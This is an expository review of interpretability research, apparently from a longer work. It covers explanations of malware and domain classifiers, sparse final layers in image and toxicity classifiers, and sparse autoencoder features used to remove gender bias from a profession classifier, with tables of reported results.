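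Because raw bytecode is hard to analyse, the researchers chose apps from three well-known malware families so that they could compare the highlighted code with published descriptions of what the malware does. An analyst with an unknown app would have no such description. But the same sequence appeared in every GoldDream sample, so an analyst would need to decode it only once to recognise it in later cases.

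The PDF classifier's features are easier to decode, but judging them still takes security knowledge. The strongest signs of malware were two counts of JavaScript elements. This makes sense because attackers often use JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the benign ones. Relying on these counts is also a weakness, since an attacker could avoid detection by leaving out the JavaScript or disguising it. The explanations also included the number of trailer sections (a standard part of a PDF's structure) and the number of boxes in US letter size. Warnecke and colleagues concluded that these had little to do with security and were artefacts of the dataset. A reader needs to know how PDF attacks work to be sure that trailer sections are irrelevant, whereas seeing that snow doesn't make an animal a wolf takes no special expertise.

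Expert knowledge can also mislead a reader. In one VulDeePecker example, a program copies 100 characters into a space for 50. The explanation highlights INT0 and INT1, the placeholders that stand for the two numbers. The network receives only these placeholders, so it cannot tell which size is larger, but a programmer would naturally read them as the sizes and assume that the classifier had detected the mismatch. Many of the other highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which made the researchers suspect that the classifier had overfitted to its training data.

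Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, reduced the reading by grouping explanations instead of shortening them. They studied classifiers that detect web domains generated by malware, using a dataset of about 1.2 million domains. Each explanation scored every character in a domain. They used an algorithm to cluster similar explanations, then reviewed the clusters by hand and found five biases. In several clusters of benign domains, for instance, the prefix "www." had high scores.

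The researchers then tested whether the prefix mattered by adding "www." to 585,907 malicious domains that the classifiers had caught. The classifiers labelled 74% of them benign. This check required access to the classifier and someone who knew what to try. The highlighted dots in domain names needed more interpretation, because the researchers had to infer that the classifier was using them to estimate the name's length and number of subdomains.

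### Experts reading ten features

Warnecke and colleagues interpreted the explanations themselves. Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2022) instead interviewed security experts for their review, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). One expert had more than ten years of experience, knew how to build malware defences, and had used explanation methods once before. This expert read the top ten features from each of eight methods for a PDF classifier similar to Mimicus+.

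The expert immediately said that they would use only methods that ranked pos_image_avg first, followed by pos_image_max and pos_image_min. These names appear to describe where images sit in the file. Only integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, produced that order. Even ten features were not enough of an explanation for the expert, who wanted to know why the methods had picked certain features and asked for a verbal explanation and actual examples in which a feature had helped.

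The expert's experience made it quick to read the lists, but the expert was judging how plausible they were, not how faithful. Only the lists from Gradients and LIME counted JavaScript elements, so the expert's rule would have excluded both. This classifier may have relied less on JavaScript than Mimicus+ did, but the expert could not tell from the lists. SHAP's list included author_dot, which the expert had never considered a sign of malware and found interesting. It could be a real discovery or another artefact.

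Another expert, with over ten years of experience, looked at explanations of a suspicious sequence of ten log events. The expert needed help reading the table, especially its colours, and then disagreed with about half the methods over which event mattered most. They also wanted to know how certain each method's ranking was. Heatmaps were also hard to interpret. Of two experts who compared heatmaps of normal and manipulated images, one saw little difference, while the other saw concentrated pixels for the normal images and scattered pixels for the manipulated ones.

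The evidence is a single interview about malware and the researchers' own reading, not a controlled study. Nobody gave comparable analysts a short and a long list of features, timed them, and checked whether their conclusions about the classifier were right.

Later studies with security staff don't fill this gap. In the closest, Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 graduate students judge simulated security alerts with four styles of explanation:

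| Explanation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would change the decision | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar with optional text | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The optional text fits the idea that analysts benefit from a short explanation with more detail on request. But each person judged only four alerts per style, and the experiment had no condition without an explanation. The styles also differed in content, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of length. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting design advice preliminary.

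Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24 analysts. Participants said they preferred explanations with context to results alone, and would accept less accurate predictions if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence. These answers don't measure how well participants used explanations. Rastogi and colleagues argue that the right amount of detail depends on the job, because someone sorting alerts has seconds to decide, whereas someone investigating an attack may need the technical details. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes a related problem: analysts receive fewer cases, but each comes with dense supporting information.

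The experiment by Aonzo and colleagues suggests that a malware classifier's most important features may be unfamiliar even to specialists. They gave 72 novices and 38 experts an hour to classify 20 files. The report on each file started blank, and participants gave up points for each kind of information they revealed, out of up to 15. They mostly chose information about what the program did when it ran. Two machine learning classifiers often relied instead on static properties of the file, and their most important features were entries in its resource section, which stores items such as icons and menus. Participants almost never looked at those entries. They weren't shown any explanations, but a short and faithful list of such a classifier's top features could consist largely of items that analysts have little practice interpreting.

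## A neural network classifier with a sparse or a dense final layer

The features that a neural network computes internally have only index numbers, whereas a malware analyst can start from a feature's name, such as invoke-virtual or author_dot. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) reduced the number of these internal features that a classifier uses for each class, then tested whether this made the classifier's output easier for people to predict.

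They treat the network as two parts. The first part turns an input into a list of numbers, the deep features. The second is a linear layer that gives each class $c$ a score,

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \sum_j w_{cj} f_j(x),$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the value of deep feature $j$ for input $x$, $w_{cj}$ is that feature's weight for the class, and $b_c$ is a constant. The network picks the class with the highest score. This is the same kind of sum as in the toxicity example, with nameless features in place of words. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 2,048 deep features, and the ImageNet dataset has 1,000 classes of photographs, so a dense final layer needs about two million weights.

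### Cutting 2,048 features to about 20

Wong and colleagues left the deep features unchanged and fitted a new final layer with the elastic net, which combines the penalties of lasso and ridge regression. To predict a number $y$ from $N$ examples, the elastic net chooses the weights $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(y_i-\beta_0-x_i^\top\beta\right)^2+\lambda\left(\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j|+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2\right).$$

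The first term is the error on the training examples, and the second penalises large weights. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the mix of lasso and ridge. For classification, a loss based on predicted probabilities replaces the squared error.

The zeros come from the lasso part. The solver alternates between adjusting the weights to fit the data better and shrinking them. The shrinking step uses two small constants, $\lambda_1$ for lasso and $\lambda_2$ for ridge. It sets any weight between $-\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_1$ to exactly zero, moves every other weight closer to zero by $\lambda_1$, and divides the result by $1+\lambda_2$. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.01, a weight of 0.08 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.50 becomes about 0.396. A feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit enough to offset the shrinking. The ridge part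 tends to select strongly correlated features together, so a reader may have to interpret several nearly identical features.

The solver fits the layer for 100 values of $\lambda$, from one large enough to make every weight zero down to a thousandth of that value. This takes about six hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor. Wong and colleagues then keep the sparsest layer whose accuracy on held-out data is within 5% of the best. The number of features depends on this tolerance, which they describe as illustrative.

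An accurate ImageNet layer needed only about 20 features per class, and the toxic-comment classifiers needed fewer than ten. Sparsity often reduced accuracy only slightly. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 74.03% to 72.24% on ImageNet. The drop was larger on some other tasks, such as from 83.30% to 77.40% on a set of ten scene types and from 77.49% to 68.96% for one classifier of threatening comments. For one classifier of insults, accuracy rose from 72.72% to 77.14%.

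### What the largest weights leave out

It would be simpler to keep the dense layer and show people only its largest weights, much as lenders give applicants the principal reasons for a credit decision. Wong and colleagues tested how much of the classifier such a truncated explanation captures. They measured each layer's accuracy with only its $k$ largest-weighted features, and then with only the others:

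| Classifier | k | All, dense | All, sparse | Top k, dense | Top k, sparse | Others, dense | Others, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5 | 83.33% | 82.47% | 55.35% | 82.33% | 57.87% | 50.00% |
| Film review sentiment | 5 | 91.51% | 90.37% | 53.10% | 90.37% | 91.28% | 50.92% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 10 | 74.03% | 72.24% | 58.46% | 69.78% | 55.22% | 10.84% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 10 | 61.23% | 59.99% | 28.99% | 45.82% | 34.65% | 19.83% |
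| Ten scene types, ordinary | 10 | 83.30% | 77.40% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 81.20% | 10.00% |

With only its top five features, the dense layer classified toxic comments correctly 55.35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sparse layer lost almost no accuracy when limited to its own top five. In the sentiment classifier, a more extreme case, the dense layer did almost as well without its top five features as with them, so anyone who studied those five would have spent time on features the classifier could do without.

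The top features may contain more information than these accuracies suggest. On obscene comments, the dense layer's accuracy was 50.03% with only its top five features, 50.00% with only the others, and 80.41% with both. Half the test comments were obscene, so an accuracy this close to 50% suggests that the classifier gave nearly every comment the same label. The constant in the sum suits the full set of features, so removing either group probably pushed almost every sum to the same side of the threshold. A new constant might have recovered some of the accuracy, but a reader who adds up the displayed weights would make the same error as the truncated layer.

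Truncating a dense layer doesn't always reduce accuracy this much. For the ten scene types, the dense layer was as accurate with ten features as with all of them. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a wider version of ResNet-50 fell only from 77.07% to 72.42%. Truncating a sparse layer isn't always safe either. In three of the twelve comment-classification tasks in the paper's appendix, the sparse layer scored exactly 50% with only its top five features.

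### Matching photographs to five nameless features

In the human study, crowd workers had to work out from a few features what the classifier was detecting. Wong and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet classes and made 1,000 tasks for each layer, ten per class. Each task showed five features that the layer used for one class, picked at random from those whose weights were more than 5% of the largest weight. Workers saw each feature as a feature visualisation, an artificial image that a program adjusts until it activates the feature as strongly as possible. Below each image was the feature's weight, rescaled from 0 to 100.

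Workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the five patterns, without seeing the name of the class. The researchers ranked all the test images by the probability the model gave the class, then picked one from the top 0.01%, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th. The correct answer was the photograph with the highest probability, even if it didn't show that class, so this was a simulation test. Five workers did each task, and the researchers took a majority vote weighted by confidence.

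| Correct answers | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.61% | 63.02% |
| Correct photograph shows the class | 44.02% | 72.22% |
| Correct photograph shows another class | 30.64% | 57.33% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 33.33%. The margin of error on the overall figures is about three percentage points, so workers could use the sparse layer's features but did little or no better than chance with the dense layer's. The sparse layer's advantage also held when the classifier favoured a photograph of something else, so workers weren't succeeding only by recognising the right object. A single worker might do worse than 63%, since that figure is for a vote among workers.

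However, everyone saw five randomly chosen features, so the study did not compare a short explanation with a long one. Five is about 13% of the 39.18 features per class that the sparse layer used on average in this experiment. It is about 0.2% of the dense layer's 2,048 features, although the share is higher if many of that layer's weights fell below the 5% cut-off. The sparse layer's features might have been more informative individually, or five of them might have covered more of the decision. Showing some workers the five largest weights and others the full list could help separate these possibilities.

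The study also doesn't measure how long a full reading would take, but workers' pay in *Salient ImageNet* (2021) allows a rough estimate. The workers judged whether a feature of a similar network responded to an object or its background, based on the five photographs that activated it most, with heatmaps and exaggerated versions. They earned $0.10 per task and $8 an hour on average, which implies about 45 seconds per feature. At this rate, the 39 features for one class would take 29 minutes and all 2,048 would take almost 26 hours. This would save a lot of time, but half an hour is still a lot of reading for one class. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), covered just five features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious class–feature pairs out of 5,000. Judging every pair once at the same speed would take about 62 hours, and the researchers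 used several judgements per pair.

### Features that people can read

The network in the human study was adversarially trained, meaning it was trained on images with small changes designed to fool it. Wong and colleagues used such networks for the image examples in their main text because feature visualisations of ordinary networks are often hard to interpret. Adversarial training reduced accuracy far more than sparsity did. With dense final layers, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 74.03% on ImageNet and the adversarially trained one scored 61.23%. The sparse version of the latter, used in the human study, scored 57.65%.

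For ordinary networks, the appendix has pictures of features for a few classes, including feature visualisations and LIME patches, but no simulation test. To make a patch, the researchers took the photograph that activated a feature most and used LIME to find which parts of it were responsible for the activation. LIME here explains the value of one deep feature instead of the classifier's decision.

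The paper also includes a different human study of an ordinary ResNet-50. Workers saw six photographs that strongly activated the same feature, three from each of two classes, such as xylophones and ice lollies. They said whether the photographs shared a pattern, described it, and judged whether it belonged to the object or its surroundings. They found a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. This suggests that the benefit is not limited to adversarially trained networks. But six photographs can share a pattern unrelated to why the feature responded, and the workers didn't predict the classifier's output.

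People find photographs more useful than artificial images in general. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. People used example images to decide which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. When the examples were feature visualisations, they did significantly better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on an ordinary one, which supports Wong and colleagues' choice. Real photographs helped far more than visualisations on both networks. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) had also found that real photographs were more informative, and that experts did no better than lay people. Workers in the simulation study saw only visualisations, so they might have done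 better than 63% with photographs.

A visualisation can also mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that, in most of its layers, one well-known network processes visualisations of its last-layer features along very different paths from natural images. A reader may therefore fully understand a visualisation and still be wrong about how the feature responds to a photograph.

Wong and colleagues also asked people to recognise single features in images that the adversarially trained network had misclassified. For 26% of the errors with the sparse layer, setting a single feature to zero would have corrected the prediction. Workers who saw neither the true label nor the predicted one said that this feature's visualisation matched the image 70.70% of the time, compared with 16.63% for a random feature. So people can often see what caused a mistake once the responsible feature has been found,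 and a program can find it without human analysis by trying setting each feature to zero.

### Identity terms in a toxicity classifier

Deep features in text classifiers are easier to interpret because the explanation can use words. Wong and colleagues ran LIME on every sentence in a validation set to estimate how much each word raised or lowered a given feature. They averaged each word's estimates and put the 30 words with the largest averages in a word cloud.

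The researchers applied this to Toxic-BERT, a classifier already known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. With the sparse layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for features that detect toxicity. With the dense layer, such words made up only 7.5%, even when they looked at the top ten features instead of the top five. The dense classifier has the same bias, but the bias is much harder to see in a list of only the top features.

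Debiased-BERT is a version trained to reduce this bias. Identity words no longer stood out as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that detect non-toxic comments. The classifier seemed to have started treating mentions of these groups as evidence that a comment was not toxic.

To test this, the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse version had labelled correctly. The label changed to non-toxic for 74.4% of them. The original Debiased-BERT, with its dense layer, labelled 62.2% of the altered sentences non-toxic, so the word clouds led the researchers to a problem that the original classifier also has. The size of the effect is less clear. The three examples in the paper started with toxicity scores of 0.51 or 0.52, barely above the threshold of 0.5, and the researchers don't report what happens when they add a neutral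 word. The original classifier may also have labelled some of the sentences non-toxic before the change.

Readers of these word clouds have to notice that many of the words name groups of people and decide that those words shouldn't affect a toxicity score, but they don't need to understand neural networks. They also have to check the sign of each feature's weight for toxicity, because a word that raises a feature counts towards toxicity if the weight is positive and against it if the weight is negative. The researchers read the word clouds themselves and already knew about Toxic-BERT's bias, so this doesn't show how often an outsider would spot the problem.

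Bias can also be measured without word clouds, but someone first has to choose the terms to test. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) describes tests of another toxicity classifier on 77,000 sentences generated from templates and 50 identity terms. A word cloud can reveal terms that nobody thought to test, but finding out how much they matter requires a test like the one with "christianity".

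Word clouds can also give a false impression of what a feature does. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that a unit can appear to represent one simple concept, such as song titles, in one dataset and show a different pattern in another. Comparing a feature's word clouds across several sets of comments would guard against this, but it would require more reading.

Wong and colleagues provide some evidence that the word clouds reflect what the classifiers use. In film reviews labelled positive, they replaced a positive word with a negative one from the same feature's cloud, such as "marvel" with "failure". The swap flipped the label 73.1% of the time with the sparse layer and 52.2% with the dense one. Many such swaps would change the sentiment for any reader, so the difference between the layers is more informative than either figure.

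### Objections and later designs

Retraining the final layer to be sparse changes the classifier. Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues (2023) object in *SPADE* that explanations of the retrained network no longer correspond to the original's predictions. Deploying the sparse version avoids this problem, because the explanation then describes the classifier in use. The objection is serious for anyone who has to explain an existing classifier, and the "christianity" test answers it for only one kind of bias.

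SPADE leaves the original network unchanged. For each image, it makes a temporary copy, removes the connections that matter least to the network's output on that image and slightly altered versions of it, and runs the usual explanation tools on the copy. To compare methods, the researchers trained networks to misclassify images containing an emoji and measured how well heatmaps located the emoji. The average score, out of 100, was 91.01 with the original network, 91.50 with Wong and colleagues' sparse layer and 96.55 with SPADE. The sparse layer improved the score only slightly, but the test measured heatmaps of single images and didn't assess whether people can predict the classifier's behavior from its features.

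Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran a study related to the simulation study, using 24 volunteers and an ordinary ResNet-50. Volunteers saw a visualisation of the unit for an unnamed class and chose which of two image regions activated it. Their choice matched a heatmap method's choice 69.8% of the time with SPADE and 56.7% without it, partly because volunteers said less often that they couldn't decide. SPADE may therefore make ordinary networks easier to read, but the reader has to look at a new visualisation for each image. Features in a fixed sparse layer keep their meaning from one image to the next.

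Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, made the final layer even sparser, with an average of five features per class. With Wong and colleagues' method, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 58.0%, from 76.1% for the dense network. When they instead trained the network to produce more varied features and then adjusted those features to suit the sparse layer, accuracy was 76.7%. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability via Bayesian Non-negative Decision Layer* (2025) reports 75.7% with 0.24% of the weights in use, also about five features per class. Most of the accuracy lost at this level of sparsity therefore seems to come from keeping the deep features fixed.

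Even with five features per class, a reader may have to interpret all 2,048 to understand the whole classifier. *Take 5* therefore also limits the total to 50, which lowers accuracy on ImageNet to 72.8%. At 45 seconds each, someone could look at all 50 features in under 40 minutes. *QPM* (2025) gives another reason for limiting the total. If a network has many features and each class may use only a few, the features tend to become detectors for single classes. An explanation that a bird is a robin because the robin feature is active doesn't tell the reader which characteristics of the bird the classifier used, even though it is very easy to read.

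When many classes share a few features, each feature may have to respond to several unrelated things. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann et al., 2026) trained a network with 50 features, five per class, on a mixture of bird and car photographs. Many features served both birds and cars, which share little besides colour. The paper then split such features into separate concepts, as sparse autoencoders also aim to do, and its method separated the birds from the cars every time. With a simpler splitting method, the classifier's predictions were most precise at about two concepts per feature. A reader would then have roughly 100 concepts to interpret instead of 50 features, though each concept should be easier to name.

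## Sorting sparse autoencoder features by hand to correct a classifier

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces a network's internal features with new ones that should be easier to interpret, whereas a sparse final layer uses fewer of the existing features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to correct a biased classifier. They examined 67 features one at a time and switched off those they judged irrelevant to the task.

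### Rewriting activations as a few active features

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). Marks and colleagues call each position in this list a neuron. An SAE approximates the whole list $x$ as a sum of features:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x).$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $v_i$, a list of numbers as long as $x$. The number $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is for the current token, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training makes $\epsilon(x)$ small but penalises the total size of the $f_i(x)$, which pushes most of them to zero, as the lasso penalty does with weights.

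Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activations have 512 numbers per token. Each SAE had 32,768 features, 64 times the number of neurons. The average number of features active for a token ranged from 3 to 215, depending on the part of the network. The SAEs did not capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

An SAE feature is initially identified only by an index number. To find out what it represents, a person runs a large collection of text through the model and reads the passages where the feature is most active. Marks and colleagues also looked at which tokens became more or less likely when they removed the feature. One feature was active on words about women in women's biographies and made the model more likely to produce "husband" and "née". Another was active on "nurse" and "RN".

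The examples that activate a feature most strongly can make it look more specific than it is. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a feature whose strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to be about international conflict in general. Another feature responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but weakly to "shuttled" in a story unrelated to space. Weak activations tend to matter less, so it makes sense to start with the strongest examples, but a careful reader would also check some weaker ones, which makes decoding slower.

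### Why an SAE can be too sparse

Fewer active features per token give the reader less to combine. But to reproduce the activations equally well with fewer features, an SAE usually needs a larger dictionary. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, describe this trade-off by imagining that someone sends a friend the active features, followed by the dictionary that turns them back into activations. The description length is the number of bits in the message. For each token, sending $L_0$ active features from a dictionary of $D$ takes at most about

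$$L_0(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $B$ is the number of bits needed for each feature's value and $\log_2 D$ is the number needed to say which feature it is.

They compare three ways of sending the activations of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with $B$ set to 7:

| What the sender transmits | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features from an existing SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
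| The activations themselves | 768 numbers | – | 5,376 |
| One feature for each possible 128-token text | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 13,993 |

The last figure, 13,993 bits, seems to be a mistake. The formula adds 7 to the logarithm of the dictionary size, which is about 1,999, so the total should be about 2,006 bits. Multiplying the two numbers instead gives the published figure. With the correction, the extremely sparse option still needs more bits than the SAE, but fewer than the raw activations. The comparison also favours the SAE because it reproduces only 93% of the variation, while the other two are exact.

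The formula also shows when a larger dictionary is worthwhile. Doubling the dictionary from 25,000 to 50,000 features adds one bit for each active feature, so the message gets shorter only if the number of active features falls from 65 to 62 or fewer.

A larger dictionary probably adds more work for a person than Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula reflects. Doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active feature in the formula, but it could double the work for a person who has to decode the features to understand them. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave out the bits needed to send the dictionary itself because they become negligible over a large dataset.

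Very sparse SAEs can also produce less useful features. Suppose half of a set of biographies are about women, half are about nurses, and a quarter are about women who are nurses. With one feature for "woman" and one for "nurse", the average biography activates one feature. With separate features for "female nurse", "male nurse" and "woman who isn't a nurse", the average is 0.75, so the three features score better on a measure that only counts active features. But the two features have a shorter description length, 2 bits compared with about 2.4 bits for the three, if the sender encodes each feature separately. The two features are also better for removing gender from a classifier while keeping profession, because "female nurse" combines gender and profession, so neither keeping nor removing it would work well.

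Ayonrinde and colleagues call this undesirable feature splitting. Minimising description length doesn't always prevent it, because a combined feature gives a shorter description when two things occur together often enough.

They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The densest SAEs had features that looked like small fragments or points, and the sparsest had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description length had features like pen strokes, which different digits could share. An SAE with whole-digit features needs very few active features per image, but those features reveal little about what the digit is made of.

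### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every biography in it correctly by gender alone. Their test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

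They first trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over each biography. Then they ranked the SAE features by causal effect. If $m(x)$ is the classifier's loss on a biography, the effect of feature $i$ is

$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x),$$

the change in the loss when the feature is set to zero. Measuring this separately for hundreds of thousands of features would be slow, so they estimated it from gradients at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. Sixty-seven features had effects above their threshold.

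The researchers inspected all 67 features themselves and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession, many of which detected gendered pronouns or names. They set those 55 to zero, which left 12, including the feature for nursing words and one for science and academia. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with the 55 features still set to zero.

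They don't report how long the reading took. At the 45 seconds per feature estimated earlier from workers' pay in *Salient ImageNet*, 67 features would take about 50 minutes. This is a rough estimate, since those features came from images and reading text may be slower. The ranking saved far more than 50 minutes of work, because without it nobody could have known which 67 features to read.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Output matches gender | Profession correct, worst group |
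|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The ideal value for the gender column is 50%, because half the people in each profession are women. With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data, even though its training data included no male nurses or female professors.

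Choosing the features by hand worked well. For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these gave the same overall accuracy as removing the features chosen by hand, but lower accuracy for the worst-performing group.

SHIFT's main advantage over methods that need balanced data is that a person doesn't have to know in advance what the classifier is wrongly using. In this experiment, however, the researchers did know, because they had built the gender bias into the training set. Pronouns and names are also about as easy to recognise as snow in the background of a wolf photo. The experiment shows that removing the right features works, but giving the 67 features to people who didn't know about the bias would better test whether a person can pick out the right ones. The task would be harder still if the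 unintended signal were something like writing style.

### Neurons that nobody could sort

Marks and colleagues also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any token in a sentence that contained capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell whether it had more to do with gender or profession.

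They therefore gave the neurons an artificial advantage by using the balanced data, rather than human judgement, to choose the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing these raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%, and the classifier's output still matched gender 73.2% of the time. Decoding the neurons was probably not the only problem, since even choosing them using gender labels didn't separate gender from profession well.

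The comparison may slightly understate how well neurons can work, because information that an SAE puts in a few features may be spread over many neurons. When the researchers studied how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects, fewer than 100 SAE features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. These counts aren't strictly comparable, because one error term can represent a lot of unexplained activity. Removing more than 55 neurons might have worked better, but if hundreds of neurons are relevant, sorting them by hand would take far longer, even if people could interpret them.

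To check whether other people found the features easier to interpret, the researchers asked them to describe neurons and SAE features and rate each one's interpretability from 0 to 100:

| How the researchers chose them | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| 30 with the largest effect on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| 30 with the largest effect on the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

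The SAE features most important to the profession classifier were much easier to interpret than random ones. This helps with SHIFT, because these are the features a person has to read. A random feature scored only 52.8 for interpretability, so people would probably find a typical feature in the dictionary harder to understand.

Marks and colleagues call the raters crowdworkers but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They acknowledge that this affected the results and expect that a random sample of people would vary more. The ratings also measure how interpretable a feature seemed to the raters, who can be confident but wrong. Raters often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

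### Fewer features to sort

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, made the ranking step faster with a method called CircuitLasso. It fits a lasso regression that predicts the label from the SAE features at one layer, then ranks the features by the size of their coefficients. A person still has to find the gender features by hand. The researchers repeated the profession experiment on Pythia-70M and on two larger language models from Google's Gemma 2 family:

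| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected: SHIFT | 49 | 65 | 71 |
| Features selected: CircuitLasso | 41 | 55 | 59 |
| Computing time: SHIFT | 258 s | 371 s | 908 s |
| Computing time: CircuitLasso | 37 s | 47 s | 107 s |
| Profession correct: SHIFT | 88.5% | 72.8% | 77.1% |
| Profession correct: CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| Profession correct: SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% | 94.2% | 96.0% |
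| Profession correct: CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% | 95.1% | 96.9% |
| Profession correct: 20 keywords | 83.3% | 90.1% | 94.7% |

CircuitLasso cut the number of features from SHIFT's 49 to 41 and the computing time by a factor of seven or more. These times exclude manual interpretation, which could easily take longer than everything else. At 45 seconds per feature, reading 41 features would take about half an hour, while the faster ranking saves less than four minutes on Pythia-70M. The count of 49 for SHIFT matches neither the 67 features that Marks and colleagues inspected nor the 55 they removed, so the two papers' counts may not measure the same thing.

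Removing features worked less well on the larger models until the researchers retrained the classifier. On Gemma-2-2B, SHIFT's accuracy for the worst group was 43.7% before retraining and 92.4% after.

The keyword method is a useful comparison because nobody has to interpret a feature. In Marks and colleagues' version, a person lists 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". The classifier then receives only 20 numbers for each biography, each measuring how similar the model's activations are to its activations for one of the words. On both Gemma models, this beat SHIFT and CircuitLasso without retraining, and on Gemma-2-9B it came within about two percentage points of them with retraining. For someone who only wants a less biased classifier, listing 20 words may be a better use of time than reading dozens of features, but it doesn't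 show what the original classifier was using.

### A language model as the judge

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the human judge in SHIFT with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wanted to compare SAEs, and sorting each one's features by hand would take far too long. For each feature, they gave Claude the five passages that activated it most and the five tokens it promoted most. Claude then scored how closely the feature related to each concept, from 0 to 4, which is easier than describing the feature's activations in prose.

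Claude often gave a score of 0 to features that were related to a concept. In SHIFT, this mistake could remove a feature that the classifier needs, so the researchers counted any score of 1 or more as related. They also labelled 60 examples by hand and adjusted the prompt after reviewing the disagreements. Claude's agreement with their labels then reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). These values may be too high, because the researchers appear to have measured agreement on the same examples they used to improve the prompt.

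To score an SAE, Karvonen and colleagues calculate how much of the possible improvement in accuracy it achieves:

$$\frac{A_{\text{after removal}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced data}} - A_{\text{original}}}.$$

For the original SHIFT experiment, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86.

Scores with and without Claude's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the researchers suggest that a faster version without a judge is often good enough for comparing SAEs. Correcting a classifier may still need judgement, because two versions can agree on which SAE is better while removing different features. The version without a judge also chooses features by their effect on a classifier trained to predict gender, so someone must already know that gender is the problem and have labels for it.

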